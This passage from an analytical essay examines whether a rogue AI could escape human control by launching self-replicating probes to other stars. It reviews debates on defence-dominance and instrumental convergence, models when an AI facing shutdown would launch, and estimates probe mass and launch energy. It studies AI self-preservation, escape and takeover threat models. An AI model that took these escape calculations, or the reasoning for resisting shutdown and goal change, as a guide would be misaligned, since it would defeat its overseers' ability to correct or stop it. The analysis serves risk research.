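Even if the chase fails and the colony becomes too strong to remove, it won't necessarily get everything. Lukas Finnveden gave the main reason in comments on Stone's essay, where he doubted that self-replicating machines could bring down a galactic civilisation. He noted that Stross's scenario, which Stone had quoted, was about machines killing civilisations that didn't yet have advanced technology. A technologically advanced civilisation could probably watch for any weapons the machines were building and destroy them in time.

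Finnveden's best guess was that conflict in space is defence-dominant, meaning that holding resources is much easier than seizing them. To destroy a very distant target, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a tiny area, and the defender can make aiming harder by moving the target unpredictably. Finnveden called this just one argument and wasn't very confident in it, but he put the chance that attackers have the advantage below 50 per cent.

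Sharmake went further and thought that a civilisation with even one Dyson swarm would be practically impossible to wipe out, unless we are badly wrong about physics.

Applied to an escape from Earth, this reasoning does not dispute the first five premises. The rogue AI keeps Alpha Centauri, or wherever it went, and any other stars it reaches first. People keep the solar system and send out their own probes, perhaps in the opposite direction while the rogue seed is still building. The two then coexist, probably on bad terms, and neither can gain much by attacking. Finnveden assumed that people had solved alignment and had highly capable AI on their side, so the civilisation he imagined was well equipped to keep watch.

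Millidge began his essay with almost this situation, asking how worried we should be if aligned AIs had settled our galaxy while rogue AIs were loose in others. He concluded that the universe would probably end up divided fairly cleanly, with short wars only where two colonisers reached the same galaxy at about the same time. Even a paperclip maximiser would leave its neighbours alone, because an invasion would use more resources than it gained and leave fewer paperclips overall. An AI that wanted to destroy its neighbours for its own reasons would be an exception, since it might fight even if it lost resources by doing so.

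Wiblin describes the outcome as a stable patchwork in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first. He also thinks a prepared civilisation could find and remove hostile self-replicating probes that entered its territory, provided its monitoring had enough backups to keep working under attack. That condition is hard to meet, but meeting it would give people some control over how much they lost.

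Stone has moved towards this position. In his 2025 essay, he expected attackers to win wars between star systems. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, he guesses that a defender with a Dyson swarm would need only a fifth of its energy, and perhaps as little as a twentieth, to hold off an equal attacker using all of its own.

A civilisation could also put some of its settlements out of reach. Jelle Donders, another commenter on the 2025 essay, suggested that probes flying apart at nearly twice the speed of light would be safe from any disaster that started elsewhere. Another reader, Dan_Keys, pointed out that speeds close to that of light don't simply add up. Two probes that leave home in opposite directions at 0.7*c* move at about 0.94*c* relative to each other, and something travelling at the speed of light could still reach both. But rogue probes are slower than light,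 and they would never gain on human probes that had left earlier in the same direction and at the same speed, unless the human probes stopped.

Easy defence also protects the rogue colony. Aviel Parrack, who also commented on Stone's essay, used to think that a defence-dominant universe would be safe enough, because a civilisation could scatter hidden settlements between the stars and no rival would bother to hunt them all down. Parrack had in mind the "locusts" described by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, civilisations that put everything into spreading. Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* questions the common assumption that aligning AI and then letting everyone compete will turn out fine. Parrack came to share the concern. If defence is easy, people would survive but could not stop a colony from filling its own territory with suffering. This outcome might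 seem tolerable if we count only the stars lost and ignore what happens around them.

### The launch would not be the decisive event

To launch a probe, an AI must first design a machine that no human team can build, get the materials and a launcher, and either escape notice or beat the people who try to stop it. An AI that can do all this can probably take over the Earth, and may already have done so. In that case, people lost the future before the launch, and the probe only extends the AI's control to other stars.

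If the AI launches because it is losing on Earth, its opponents hold Earth's factories and launch sites, and they can use them to stop the launch, chase the probe or settle other stars first. On this view, the probe will probably fail unless the AI is already winning on Earth, in which case the launch comes too late to matter.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* has the most developed version of the second half of this argument. It divides the struggle for the future into three stages, for control of the Earth, then the solar system, then the Galaxy. Stone thinks whoever wins an early stage can keep everyone else out of the later ones. He imagines two rivals in about 2040, after AI has greatly sped up technology. One sends a craft to Alpha Centauri to build a Dyson swarm there and spread through the Galaxy. The other mines asteroids in the solar system and builds a swarm around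 the Sun.

Stone thinks the rival who stays home and builds a swarm around the Sun has the better plan. It takes fewer resources to start, is harder to disrupt, and gets probes to distant stars sooner, because the swarm can power thousands of launches. He estimates that a thousandth of a full swarm would supply 700 million times as much energy as the Earth generates. The owner could use the swarm to stop anyone else from reaching the stars. The rival who left early would be on a long, resource-intensive flight without a swarm to push the craft, and the swarm's owner could interfere with any laser that was pushing it.

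A small lead could be enough to gain control of the solar system, because the first solar collectors power the building of more. In Stone's model, a swarm's collecting area grows to about 80 times its starting size in four years. A competitor starting four years after a 500 million dollar investment would therefore have to spend 40 billion dollars to catch up. A rogue AI that wanted the Galaxy would do better to take control of the Sun first, and it would then have little left to escape from in the solar system.

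Stone guesses that the contest on Earth will determine about 70 per cent of the long-term future, the contest in the solar system about 30 per cent, and interstellar expansion almost none of it. A commenter he calls Tom suspected that even this gives space too much weight. Tom thought economies still have so much room to grow on Earth that the fastest-growing side could gain an unbeatable lead without leaving the planet. Stone replied that growth on Earth might eventually slow or reach a limit, which would favour whoever had started building in space first. But he was open to the idea that the contest in the solar system won't matter much.

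Sharmake expected a similar order of events for a different reason. He thought a superintelligence would take over the world before humanity became spacefaring, because building an AI that can develop space is much easier than developing space without one. He didn't assume it would be hostile. If it were, its first interstellar probe would be a result of the disaster, so anyone hoping to prevent the disaster would have to act before any probe existed.

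Some of these views are compatible. One person could expect a chase to succeed and also think the loss would be limited if it failed. Someone who thinks the contest on Earth usually decides the outcome could still fear the rare case in which a defeated AI successfully launches a probe. The table shows where each view departs from the numbered argument.

| View | Premise denied | Main reason | What it depends on |
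|---|---|---|---|
| The launch is a point of no return | None | A growing colony is hard to reach and soon too strong to remove | All five premises holding at once, and the colony continuing to spread |
| People could still undo the launch | 3, and also 5 while the colony is young | A missile need not brake, and later craft will be faster | How soon a pursuer leaves and how fast it travels |
| The loss would be real but limited | The step from 5 to 6 | Each side can hold what it settles | Whether people are watchful and settle enough space in time |
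| The launch would not be the decisive event | The unstated assumption that people still had the future to lose; if they did, 2 or 3 | An AI able to launch has probably won already, and whoever controls industry at home controls access to space | Whether an AI could launch a probe without first winning on Earth |

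## Would a rogue AI want to send probes to other stars?

None of these four views includes an objection to the first premise, that a rogue AI would want to send a self-replicating probe to another star. The usual argument for this premise extends Bengio's reasoning that survival and control would help an AI with almost any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

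### From a chess robot to a starship

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts those tendencies. Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. If someone turns it off, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to stop them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) adds that the robot would try to break into other machines and copy itself.

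*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) extends the argument to space. Damage is usually local, so a system has a reason to keep copies of itself far apart. Most resources are in space, so it also has a reason to explore and to reach each region before anyone else. Sending a probe to another star would both put a copy far away and help the system reach new resources first.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. We therefore can't assume that a very intelligent AI would have humane aims, but we can predict some of its intermediate ones. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody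 would say they have a drive to do it. Similarly, an AI could "want" to launch a probe because it had reasons to, without feeling any urge.

Bostrom thought that expansion would take so few resources that even an AI with modest goals would have reason to expand. As in Tipler's argument, the AI would have to build only one successful probe, which Bostrom thought could eventually settle a large part of the observable universe if nobody else lives there. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use distant resources to plan for it better or defend it. Even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources after making them, to keep checking the count. Each check would add a little less certainty than the one before, but the AI would continue if it had no better use for the resources.

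This argument fits an escaping AI less well than the AI Bostrom was describing, a "singleton" with no serious rivals or opponents. He acknowledged that the possibility of powerful rivals complicates the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. A rogue AI hiding from people on Earth has opponents, and a launch could be expensive and dangerous for it.

Sending a probe would also leave the original AI on Earth, where people could still shut it down. Bostrom argues that this may not matter to software, which can copy itself and may care only that some copy goes on pursuing its goal. But that depends on how the goal is worded. A copy at Alpha Centauri would be useful to the chess robot if its goal is for chess games to be won, but not if its goal is to win them itself.

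### One star for certain, or a small chance of a million

Suppose an AI can choose between a safe option that gives it the resources of one star and a launch that has a 1 per cent chance of giving it a million stars and otherwise leaves it with nothing. The standard way to compare the two is by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The table makes this comparison for four AIs, where *u*(*n*) is the value that each puts on having *n* stars.

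| Value of *n* stars, *u*(*n*) | One star for certain | 1% chance of a million stars | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 1 | 10,000 | Launch |
| log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *n*) | 1 | 0.2 | Stay |
| *n* / (*n* + 1) | 0.5 | 0.01 | Stay |
| *n* / (*n* + 1,000) | 0.001 | 0.01 | Launch |

The AI in the top row values stars in proportion to their number, as a paperclip maximiser might. It would launch at any chance of success better than one in a million. The second AI always prefers more stars, without limit, but a million stars are worth only about 20 times as much to it as one, which isn't enough to justify a 99 per cent chance of getting nothing.

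The last two AIs have bounded goals, so no number of stars is worth more than 1 to them. One is half satisfied with a single star and stays. The other needs 1,000 stars to be half satisfied, so one star is worth almost nothing to it, and it launches. An AI with this kind of goal launches if it needs more than about 99 stars to be half satisfied. For this decision, how quickly the value levels off matters more than whether it is bounded. Launching is the better choice whenever its chance of success exceeds *u*(1) / *u*(1,000,000), the value of one star divided by the value of a million.

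These results also depend on the AI being certain to keep its one star if it stays, which it isn't if people are about to shut it down. The third AI, which stayed, would launch if its chance of keeping that star fell below 2 per cent. An AI with modest aims might therefore risk a launch when it is close to defeat, even though it would never have done so while it was secure.

An AI that can launch a probe and still keep its star isn't gambling. The third AI's expected utility then rises from 0.5 to 0.505, and all four AIs prefer to launch. Bostrom's argument assumes roughly this situation, so the disagreement is largely about whether a launch risks what the AI already has.

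Whether an AI would launch probes also depends on its patience, because an AI that discounts the future values a benefit less the longer it has to wait. Suppose an AI that values every star equally can either keep one star now or launch probes with a 1 per cent chance of gaining a million stars after 1,000 years. If it discounts by half a per cent a year, the launch is worth about 66 stars today. At 1 per cent a year, the launch is worth less than half a star, so the AI stays.

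Bostrom points out that discounting the future wouldn't make an AI stop expanding once it had begun. The benefit of a probe sent 100 million years from now is worth almost nothing today, but the resources needed to launch it are discounted in the same proportion. If one launch is worthwhile, later ones on similar terms will be too. An impatient AI would be more likely never to start.

### Reasons to hold back

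A launch might reveal an unnoticed AI, or turn people who had tolerated it against it. This risk can matter a great deal to an AI that is comfortable, though it hardly matters to one with little to lose. If the third AI could keep its star while launching, its expected gain would disappear if the launch added just over 1 per cent to the risk that people would shut it down and take the star. The first AI would launch anyway, because it values the possible million stars so much more than the one it has.

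The AI might also do better to wait, since a later probe could be more reliable, or fast enough to overtake an earlier one. At a discount rate of half a per cent a year, a ten-year delay reduces the launch's value by about 5 per cent. Raising the chance of success from 1 per cent to 1.06 per cent would more than make up for that. But if the AI also has a 10 per cent chance of being shut down each year, waiting is worthwhile only if it roughly triples the chance of success. The more likely the AI is to be shut down, the more reason it has to launch with the design it already has. Omohundro's point about arriving first also favours leaving early if someone else is preparing to settle the same stars.

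A rogue AI might also decide against sending probes because it doesn't trust its own copies. *Rogue ASI Can’t Stay Aligned to Itself*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that a rogue AI would have much the same problem controlling its agents as people have controlling AI. Capable agents are useful, but any of them might try to take over. Supervising them closely would use up the master system's attention, and the speed of light would prevent it from reacting in time to a distant revolt. The post suggests that a rational AI might therefore stay on one planet.

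A commenter replied that the AI could send an exact copy of itself, with the same goals from the start, to control less intelligent probes. If one copy did go wrong, the commenter argued, the AI would lose only one star system, surrounded by loyal ones. The author answered that copies in different circumstances would reach different conclusions about how to serve the same goal, and might persuade one another. The author added that the master would have to be lucky every time to stay in control, since the rebels would need to succeed only once.

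Error-correcting codes like those Tipler's defenders proposed can ensure that the copy arrives with the same instructions, but they would not settle this dispute, because the author is worried about what the copy later concludes from those instructions. Omohundro makes a milder version of the point, arguing that a system with many copies will still want to preserve itself because it is more certain of its own commitment to its goal than of theirs.

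The commenter's reassurance is also more convincing for a large empire than for a first launch, because the first copy has no loyal neighbours to contain it. But a disloyal copy several light-years away may not be very dangerous, and if defence is easier than attack in space, the original could tolerate it. An AI that expects people to delete it might also prefer a copy that keeps most of its goal to no copy at all. Fear of drift is therefore most likely to deter an AI that already controls the Earth and has a great deal to protect.

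### Does the argument hold for almost any goal?

Several philosophers think Omohundro and Bostrom claimed too much. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, starts by distinguishing having something from pursuing it. A billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad makes the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. By the same reasoning, a million stars might be useful to almost any AI but not worth the risk of a launch.

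Gallow then asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. He assigns a random number to each complete way the world could turn out, representing how much Sia desires it. He draws the numbers independently, with the same average for every outcome, and each number is as likely to fall a given amount above that average as below it. Sia always chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

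Gallow proves that Sia, an AI with random desires, is equally likely to prefer either option in a one-off choice between two, whatever the options are. If launching probes or staying were such a choice, the odds would be even. Biases appear when she has more options, or when one choice leads to others. She is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that give her more choices later, and, in many decisions, acts that preserve her desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources.

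Gallow's results don't clearly favour staying at home, though. A launch leaves a lot to chance, which counts against it, but a successful one would open up an enormous number of later choices. In a similar example of his, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and each time she survives she gets the same choice again. If she picks a complete plan in advance and sticks to it, she will probably play, because far more of the possible plans begin that way. Staying on Earth differs from the safe option because it leaves plenty of other choices open, including a later launch.

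Gallow also proves a minimum probability for one-off choices. If Sia has *n* options, the chance that she picks any particular one is at least 1 / 2<sup>*n*−1</sup>. An AI that could only launch, hide or bargain would have at least a one in four chance of launching. A real AI would have many more options, and with 20 the minimum is only about one in 500,000.

The weak point is the assumption that the numbers are unrelated, which means that if Sia loves a world with 1,000 paperclips, we learn nothing about how she would feel about the same world with 1,001. Goals that people can describe, or that training is likely to produce, usually have more of a pattern than this. If an AI wants more of something that takes matter and energy to make, it will tend to prefer outcomes in which it has more of both. Gallow could fairly reply that this is information about the AI's desires, and that he is disputing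 the claim that we can predict danger without any such information. He concludes that we need empirical work on what future AI systems will want, if they want anything.

His finding that agents tend to keep their desires also bears on whether a distant copy would preserve its goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires it to. They argue that an AI that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. If they are right, rationality alone would not keep a copy loyal to its original goal.

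A comment quoted on a forum page for *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* suggests a way around the problem. An AI might judge every future state of the world by the values it holds now, written as E[Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *V*<sub>*t*0</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)]. Here *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the state of the world at time *t*, *V*<sub>*t*0</sub> is the AI's present way of valuing states, and E means expected value. Such an AI would resist changes to its goal because it would judge the results worse by its present values. This resistance would come from what the AI values and would not follow from rationality alone. The AI would also have a reason to worry about what its copies might become.

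Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that an action helps with a goal only relative to some alternative. For example, almost whatever a man called Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people *rather than* cook and eat poison, but this matters only if he has to choose between the two. Similarly, almost any AI would do better by seeking extreme resources than by seeking none, but it doesn't follow that it would do better than by seeking a moderate amount.

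Many goals require only moderate resources. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class would fail by becoming too rich. Sharadin accepts that some goals, such as calculating digits of pi, are open-ended, but argues that even for these goals, pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail more disastrously.

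Whether a launch would serve an AI's goals depends on what else the AI could do. If the alternative were deletion, launching would help with nearly any goal that extends into the future, but it would help with far fewer if the AI could keep running quietly in a data centre. Sharadin notes that we could remove the choice between extreme resources and none by guaranteeing every agent, including artificial ones, a basic income. People might similarly weaken the case for a launch by leaving a rogue AI an acceptable alternative to being destroyed. This wouldn't satisfy the AI in the top row of the table, which would give up a guaranteed star for a very small chance of a million stars.

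Bostrom's paperclip checker is the natural reply to the gum example. An AI can never be completely certain it has achieved its goal, so more resources might always help a little. But such a small benefit would justify a launch only if the launch used very few resources and carried very little risk. If it endangered the 32 paperclips already made, or the AI's chance to protect them, a moderate AI would have good reason not to try.

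Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for existential risk from AI uses two different ideas of intelligence. The claim that AI will escape human control needs general intelligence, while the claim that any intelligence can go with any goal makes sense only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. The conclusion doesn't follow if the premises use different senses of intelligence, and at least one premise is false if they use the same sense. Their argument would imply that a rogue AI with a mind broad enough to outwit humanity could also ask whether its goal was worth pursuing.

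Haggstrom (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the standard argument survives. Bostrom's paper also has an answer, since by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means, and he thinks an agent could be superb at all of these without being moved by moral facts. An AI might consider whether paperclips are worthwhile and still carry on making them. Building and launching a probe looks like a problem of engineering and strategy, so instrumental intelligence might be enough. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

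In the self-published essay *Against Grabby Expansion*, Sebastian (2026) cites Gallow, Sharadin, and Müller and Cannon to argue that the idea of self-replicating probes reflects industrial economies more than how minds work.

The critics have a good case against the claim that almost any superintelligent AI would seek unlimited resources. But a single AI with a suitable goal and the means to launch would be enough for an escape, even if 99 others stayed. The objections are better evidence that fewer AIs would try than that none would. How much that lowers the risk depends on how many AIs ever get the chance.

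### Which goals would favour a launch

A rogue AI would be most likely to launch probes if its goal required a great deal of matter and energy, the benefit from more of them levelled off late or never, and results could take centuries. The goal would also have to include what a copy of the AI achieves far away. Making as many paperclips as possible fits well, because paperclips made at another star count towards the total. Calculating digits of pi fits too, unless somebody on Earth has to receive the digits.

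Other goals give an AI little reason to leave the solar system. Gallow imagines an AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Collecting resources would just delay the milk. Bostrom mentions an AI that counts the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. It might find a use for more computers, but Alpha Centauri would be a poor place for them because their results would take 4.37 years to reach Earth. An AI that cares about particular people, or about a task with a deadline, has similarly little reason to leave unless it has a strong reason to fear shutdown.

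Wanting to survive may not be enough reason for an AI to send probes to other stars. It could keep a backup in another country, on the Moon or in the asteroid belt, probably for far less than the cost of an interstellar probe. It would have more reason to go to another star if it expected its opponents to search the whole solar system, or if it also wanted the star's resources.

There is little evidence on whether current AI systems have goals that would favour a launch. One impression, from the comment on the timing problem, is that they "seem to be a bit like that" in wanting to preserve their present values. Gallow mentions a reason to expect more limited goals, which is that an AI trained for a particular task may be more likely to want to do that task than to have some random desire. Most tasks come to an end, and an AI that cared only about finishing one would have no use for a million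 stars. But training could also produce an open-ended aim, such as getting the highest possible score.

To predict whether a rogue AI would want to send probes to other stars, researchers would need to know how it weighs a certain gain against a small chance of an enormous one, how far into the future its concerns extend, and whether it treats a copy's success as its own. They could not learn any of this just from seeing a system resist shutdown during a test. The system might only want to finish what it was doing, and moving to a nearby server would be enough for that.

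## What a launch would cost and how fast it could go

An AI deciding whether to launch would also have to consider the resources required. Bostrom expected expansion to take few resources, but the published figures support this only for some designs. Launching one probe to Alpha Centauri could take anywhere from a few seconds to millions of years of the world's energy supply, depending on the seed's mass and speed.

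Armstrong and Sandberg give the most useful figures. They designed their probes to reach other galaxies, to show that a civilisation with a Dyson swarm could easily send one to every galaxy within reach. Alpha Centauri is about three billion times closer than the farthest of those galaxies, but a probe going there also has to get up to speed and stop, so most of the calculation still applies.

### Where the 30 grams come from

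Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task they can perform. One small natural replicator is the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and builds an oak tree that makes more acorns. DNA can hold about 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits per gram, so they expect the AI's software and the blueprints to need only a few grams. They add manipulator arms and settle on a seed of 30 grams. Their upper bound of 500 tonnes comes from Freitas's REPRO, which they consider an extremely conservative design.

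The upper bound is much better supported than the 30 grams. Freitas based his figure on a list of machinery, whereas the 30 grams comes from an analogy with living things. A seed on an asteroid would have none of the soil, air and water that an acorn grows in. Storing an AI's software is also easier than running it, which takes processors, power and some way to get rid of heat.

### Why stopping takes so much mass

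The seed has to carry its own brakes, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that these are rockets. The relativistic rocket equation gives the change in speed, Δ*v*, that a rocket can achieve:

Δ*v* = *c* × tanh[(*u*/*c*) × ln(*m*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>)]

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the mass when braking starts, *m*<sub>1</sub> is the mass left at the end, and *u* is the effective speed of the exhaust. The function tanh never exceeds 1, which keeps the change in speed below *c*. Solving for the starting mass gives

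*m*<sub>0</sub> = *m*<sub>1</sub> × exp[artanh(Δ*v*/*c*) / (*u*/*c*)]

where artanh is the inverse of tanh.

The exhaust speed *u* depends on η, the fraction of the fuel's mass that turns into energy: *u*/*c* = √(2η − η²). Fusing deuterium with tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, turns 0.375 per cent of their mass into energy. Allowing for the 5 per cent of the rocket that isn't fuel reduces this to 0.356 per cent, which gives an exhaust speed of 0.0843*c*.

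To stop from 80 per cent of *c*, the probe must start braking with about 455,000 times the mass of its seed, which is about 13.6 tonnes for a 30-gram seed. That ratio is the exponential of 13.03, which is artanh(0.8), or 1.0986, divided by 0.0843.

Armstrong and Sandberg do the same for nuclear fission and for antimatter, which turns into energy when it meets ordinary matter. They then round the masses up to get three designs.

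| Brakes | Cruising speed | Mass needed to stop 30 grams | Launch mass | Flight to Alpha Centauri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of *c* | 31.1 tonnes | 35 tonnes | 8.7 years |
| Fusion | 80% of *c* | 13.6 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5.5 years |
| Antimatter | 99% of *c* | 3.2 kg | 5 kg | 4.4 years |

The masses are so large because exhaust speed and cruising speed both appear in the exponent. The same fusion rocket could stop the seed from 50 per cent of *c* with a starting mass of only 20 kilograms. Small changes in engine performance also have a large effect. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018), a later report on settling the universe quickly, assumes a fusion exhaust speed of 0.119*c*, which is about 40 per cent higher and would reduce the 13.6 tonnes to roughly 300 kilograms.

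The fission design assumes that the rocket gets 90 per cent of the available energy out of its uranium. If it got only 50 per cent, which Armstrong and Sandberg say current reactor designs could exceed, the probe would weigh about 3,500 tonnes. They admit that their claim to be conservative is probably weakest for fission.

Their rockets also gradually consume their own structure as propellant. Otherwise, a rocket that is 95 per cent fuel can weigh at most 20 times as much full as empty. At that ratio, one fusion stage could slow the probe by about 25 per cent of *c* and one fission stage by about 12 per cent, whatever the rocket's size. Stopping from the speeds in the table would take at least five stages, and the last would have to be a working nuclear rocket weighing at most a few kilograms. A bare sphere of uranium-235 must weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, and reflectors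 reduce that mass, but not to grams.

Freitas's REPRO, a more fully engineered design, is much heavier for its payload. It starts braking from 12 per cent of *c* with a mass of 107,000 tonnes and delivers about 1,000 tonnes, a ratio of 107 to 1. With Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion exhaust, the rocket equation gives about 4 to 1 for the same task. If a fusion probe braked no better than REPRO, stopping 30 grams from 50 per cent of *c* would require a starting mass of more than 50,000 tonnes instead of 20 kilograms. From 10 per cent of *c*, it would require 1.5 kilograms instead of 0.1 kilograms. Engine design therefore affects the estimates for a slow probe much less, but nobody has designed a fusion engine small enough for either of these lower masses. The reaction chamber of REPRO's smallest stage alone weighs 44 tonnes.

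A probe might avoid most of this mass by braking against something at its destination. Armstrong and Sandberg mention magnetic sails, the gravity of objects the probe passes, and the Bussard ramjet, an engine that would collect gas from space. They think such methods would be easier with a light seed and harder at high speed. To stay conservative, they leave these methods out of their calculations, but if a magnetic sail worked well, their estimates of rocket mass would be far too high.

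### The energy in one launch

Each probe gets its cruising speed from a fixed launcher, which has to supply its kinetic energy:

*E* = (γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

At 50 per cent of *c*, γ is 1.155, so the 35-tonne fission probe needs 4.87 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules. One launch would therefore take about ten months of the world's energy supply, or about 19 months if the launcher wasted half its energy, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume.

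The 15-tonne fusion probe needs 8.99 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules, about a year and a half of the world's energy supply, not counting losses in the launcher. The 5-kilogram antimatter probe needs only 2.74 × 10<sup>18</sup> joules, less than two days' supply, because it is so light. But physicists have so far made only billionths of a gram of the antimatter it would need as fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg count only the energy in the finished fuel, not the energy lost in making it.

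They also consider a 1-kilogram probe without brakes, for galaxies so distant that the expansion of space would slow it down. Their table lists its kinetic energy at 99 per cent of *c* as 5.47 × 10<sup>18</sup> joules, which must be a misprint. The formula gives 5.47 × 10<sup>17</sup>, and only that figure agrees with the total they list for launching 165 billion of these probes.

A slower probe would need far less energy. The same 35-tonne probe would need only 1.58 × 10<sup>19</sup> joules to reach 10 per cent of *c*, about ten days of the world's energy supply. It could also be much lighter, because it would need less fuel to brake. By the rocket equation, a fission probe carrying the same seed would weigh less than 400 grams, and its kinetic energy would equal about nine seconds of the world's supply. The flight would take 44 years instead of nine.

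Above half the speed of light, extra speed saves very little time on a trip as short as the one to Alpha Centauri. Going from 80 to 99 per cent of *c* shortens the flight by about a year but takes nine times as much energy per kilogram. Such speeds matter much more if the probe is heading for a distant galaxy or someone is chasing it.

The launcher may be harder to provide than the energy. A coilgun accelerates the probe along its barrel, so a higher acceleration allows a shorter barrel. At 40,000 times Earth's gravity, a coilgun would need a barrel 35 million kilometres long to reach 50 per cent of *c*. Reaching 10 per cent would still take a barrel three times as long as the distance to the Moon.

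A laser doesn't need a barrel, but it wastes energy at low speeds because light bouncing off a slow mirror keeps most of its energy. A perfect mirror accelerated to 50 per cent of *c* would turn about 42 per cent of the light's energy into motion, and one accelerated to 10 per cent of *c* would turn less than 10 per cent. The 50 per cent efficiency that Armstrong and Sandberg assume is therefore somewhat too high for a laser launch at half the speed of light, and much too high for a slow one.

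### Dust and gas

At these speeds, a speck of dust can destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that their probe can survive an impact of 800,000 joules, roughly a grenade blast, and repair any lesser damage. The smallest fatal grain then has a mass of

*m*<sub>crit</sub> = 800,000 J / [(γ − 1)*c*²]

The smallest grain that could destroy the probe has a mass of about 1.8 millionths of a gram at 10 per cent of *c*, 58 billionths at 50 per cent and 1.5 billionths at 99 per cent. Small grains are much more common than large ones, so a faster probe meets many more that could destroy it.

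The sender can make up for losses with spare probes. If fatal grains have density ρ, a probe with cross-section *A* travelling a distance *d* can expect *dA*ρ fatal collisions. Its chance of meeting none is e<sup>−*dA*ρ</sup>, so the sender needs about e<sup>*dA*ρ</sup> probes for one to arrive. That means about three probes if the expected number of collisions per trip is one, 20 if it is three, and 22,000 if it is ten. Sandberg concludes that a few spares are enough up to a certain speed or distance, beyond which the number needed soon becomes impossibly large. He adds that finding that limit would require a fairly specific model of the probe and its surroundings.

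Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the longest trips at 99 per cent of *c* would need 31 probes per galaxy, and they allow 40. For the slower designs they allow two. These figures assume that a probe could fold up to a cross-section of one square centimetre while coasting. That seems impossible for the fission design, because 35 tonnes of solid uranium in a rod with that cross-section would be 18 kilometres long.

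Interstellar space is much dustier than the space between galaxies, but Alpha Centauri is close. At Sandberg's figure for the total density of interstellar dust, a probe one square centimetre across would sweep up about 26 billionths of a gram on the way there. That is less than half the mass of the smallest grain that would destroy it at 50 per cent of *c*. Even if all the dust were in grains of that size, the probe would have a better than 60 per cent chance of arriving. A probe with a front of one square metre would sweep up 10,000 times as much dust and need a shield. Freitas gives REPRO a 50-tonne beryllium shield, which a 1,000-tonne payload can carry easily.

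Interstellar gas also hits a fast probe. By Sandberg's formula, the gas would deliver about 14 watts per square metre at 10 per cent of *c*, 2,400 at 50 per cent (nearly twice the strength of sunlight at the Earth), and more than a million at 99 per cent. He thinks a thick shield could in principle protect a probe at moderate speeds, and that dust is usually the greater problem for a small probe.

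### Heavier seeds

REPRO has a launch mass of 10.7 million tonnes, of which about 10.1 million is fusion fuel. Freitas's seed is only 443 tonnes. Because REPRO has no fixed launcher, it has to carry the fuel to accelerate everything it will later use to brake, which makes it 100 times heavier. A launcher like Armstrong and Sandberg's would reduce the probe's mass to 107,000 tonnes. Accelerating that probe to 12 per cent of *c* would still take more than a century of the world's energy supply.

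Much of the seed's weight reflects the technology of 1980. According to Ellery, the factory it carries includes excavators, haulers, chemical plants, a fabrication laboratory, assembly robots and a warehouse. He thinks 3D printing could combine some of the fabrication and assembly, and that making parts on demand would eliminate the warehouse. A probe that didn't burn fuel also wouldn't need the balloons and tankers that collect fuel from a giant planet. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later survey of the field, points out that the 1980 design left out nanotechnology. So 500 tonnes is probably too high, but none of these changes brings it anywhere near 30 grams.

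Borgue and Hein's near-term probe weighs 70 kilograms, not counting the spare electronics it carries for its copies. It depends on sunlight, so it would have to stay in the solar system. Its thrusters could change its speed by at most about 160 metres a second, which is enough to move between some asteroids, but reaching 10 per cent of *c* would require a change almost 200,000 times larger.

A probe's computer may weigh more than its factory. Centauri Dreams describes an estimate by Andreas Hein and Stephen Baxter for a probe carrying an AI with roughly human abilities. With the computers they expect around 2050, the probe would need 40 tonnes of processors, 100 tonnes of cooling radiators and 100 tonnes of solar cells. If the trend in computing continued until 2090, the payload might shrink to about a kilogram.

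Hein and Baxter's estimate uses a high figure for the brain's computing power, 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. A reader of Centauri Dreams thought the estimate far too conservative because specialised chips already use much less power. The seed might also carry only enough computing power for its first tasks and build a larger computer from local material, but it would then have to land, find ore and start mining with only the intelligence it had brought.

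### Laser sails and Breakthrough Starshot

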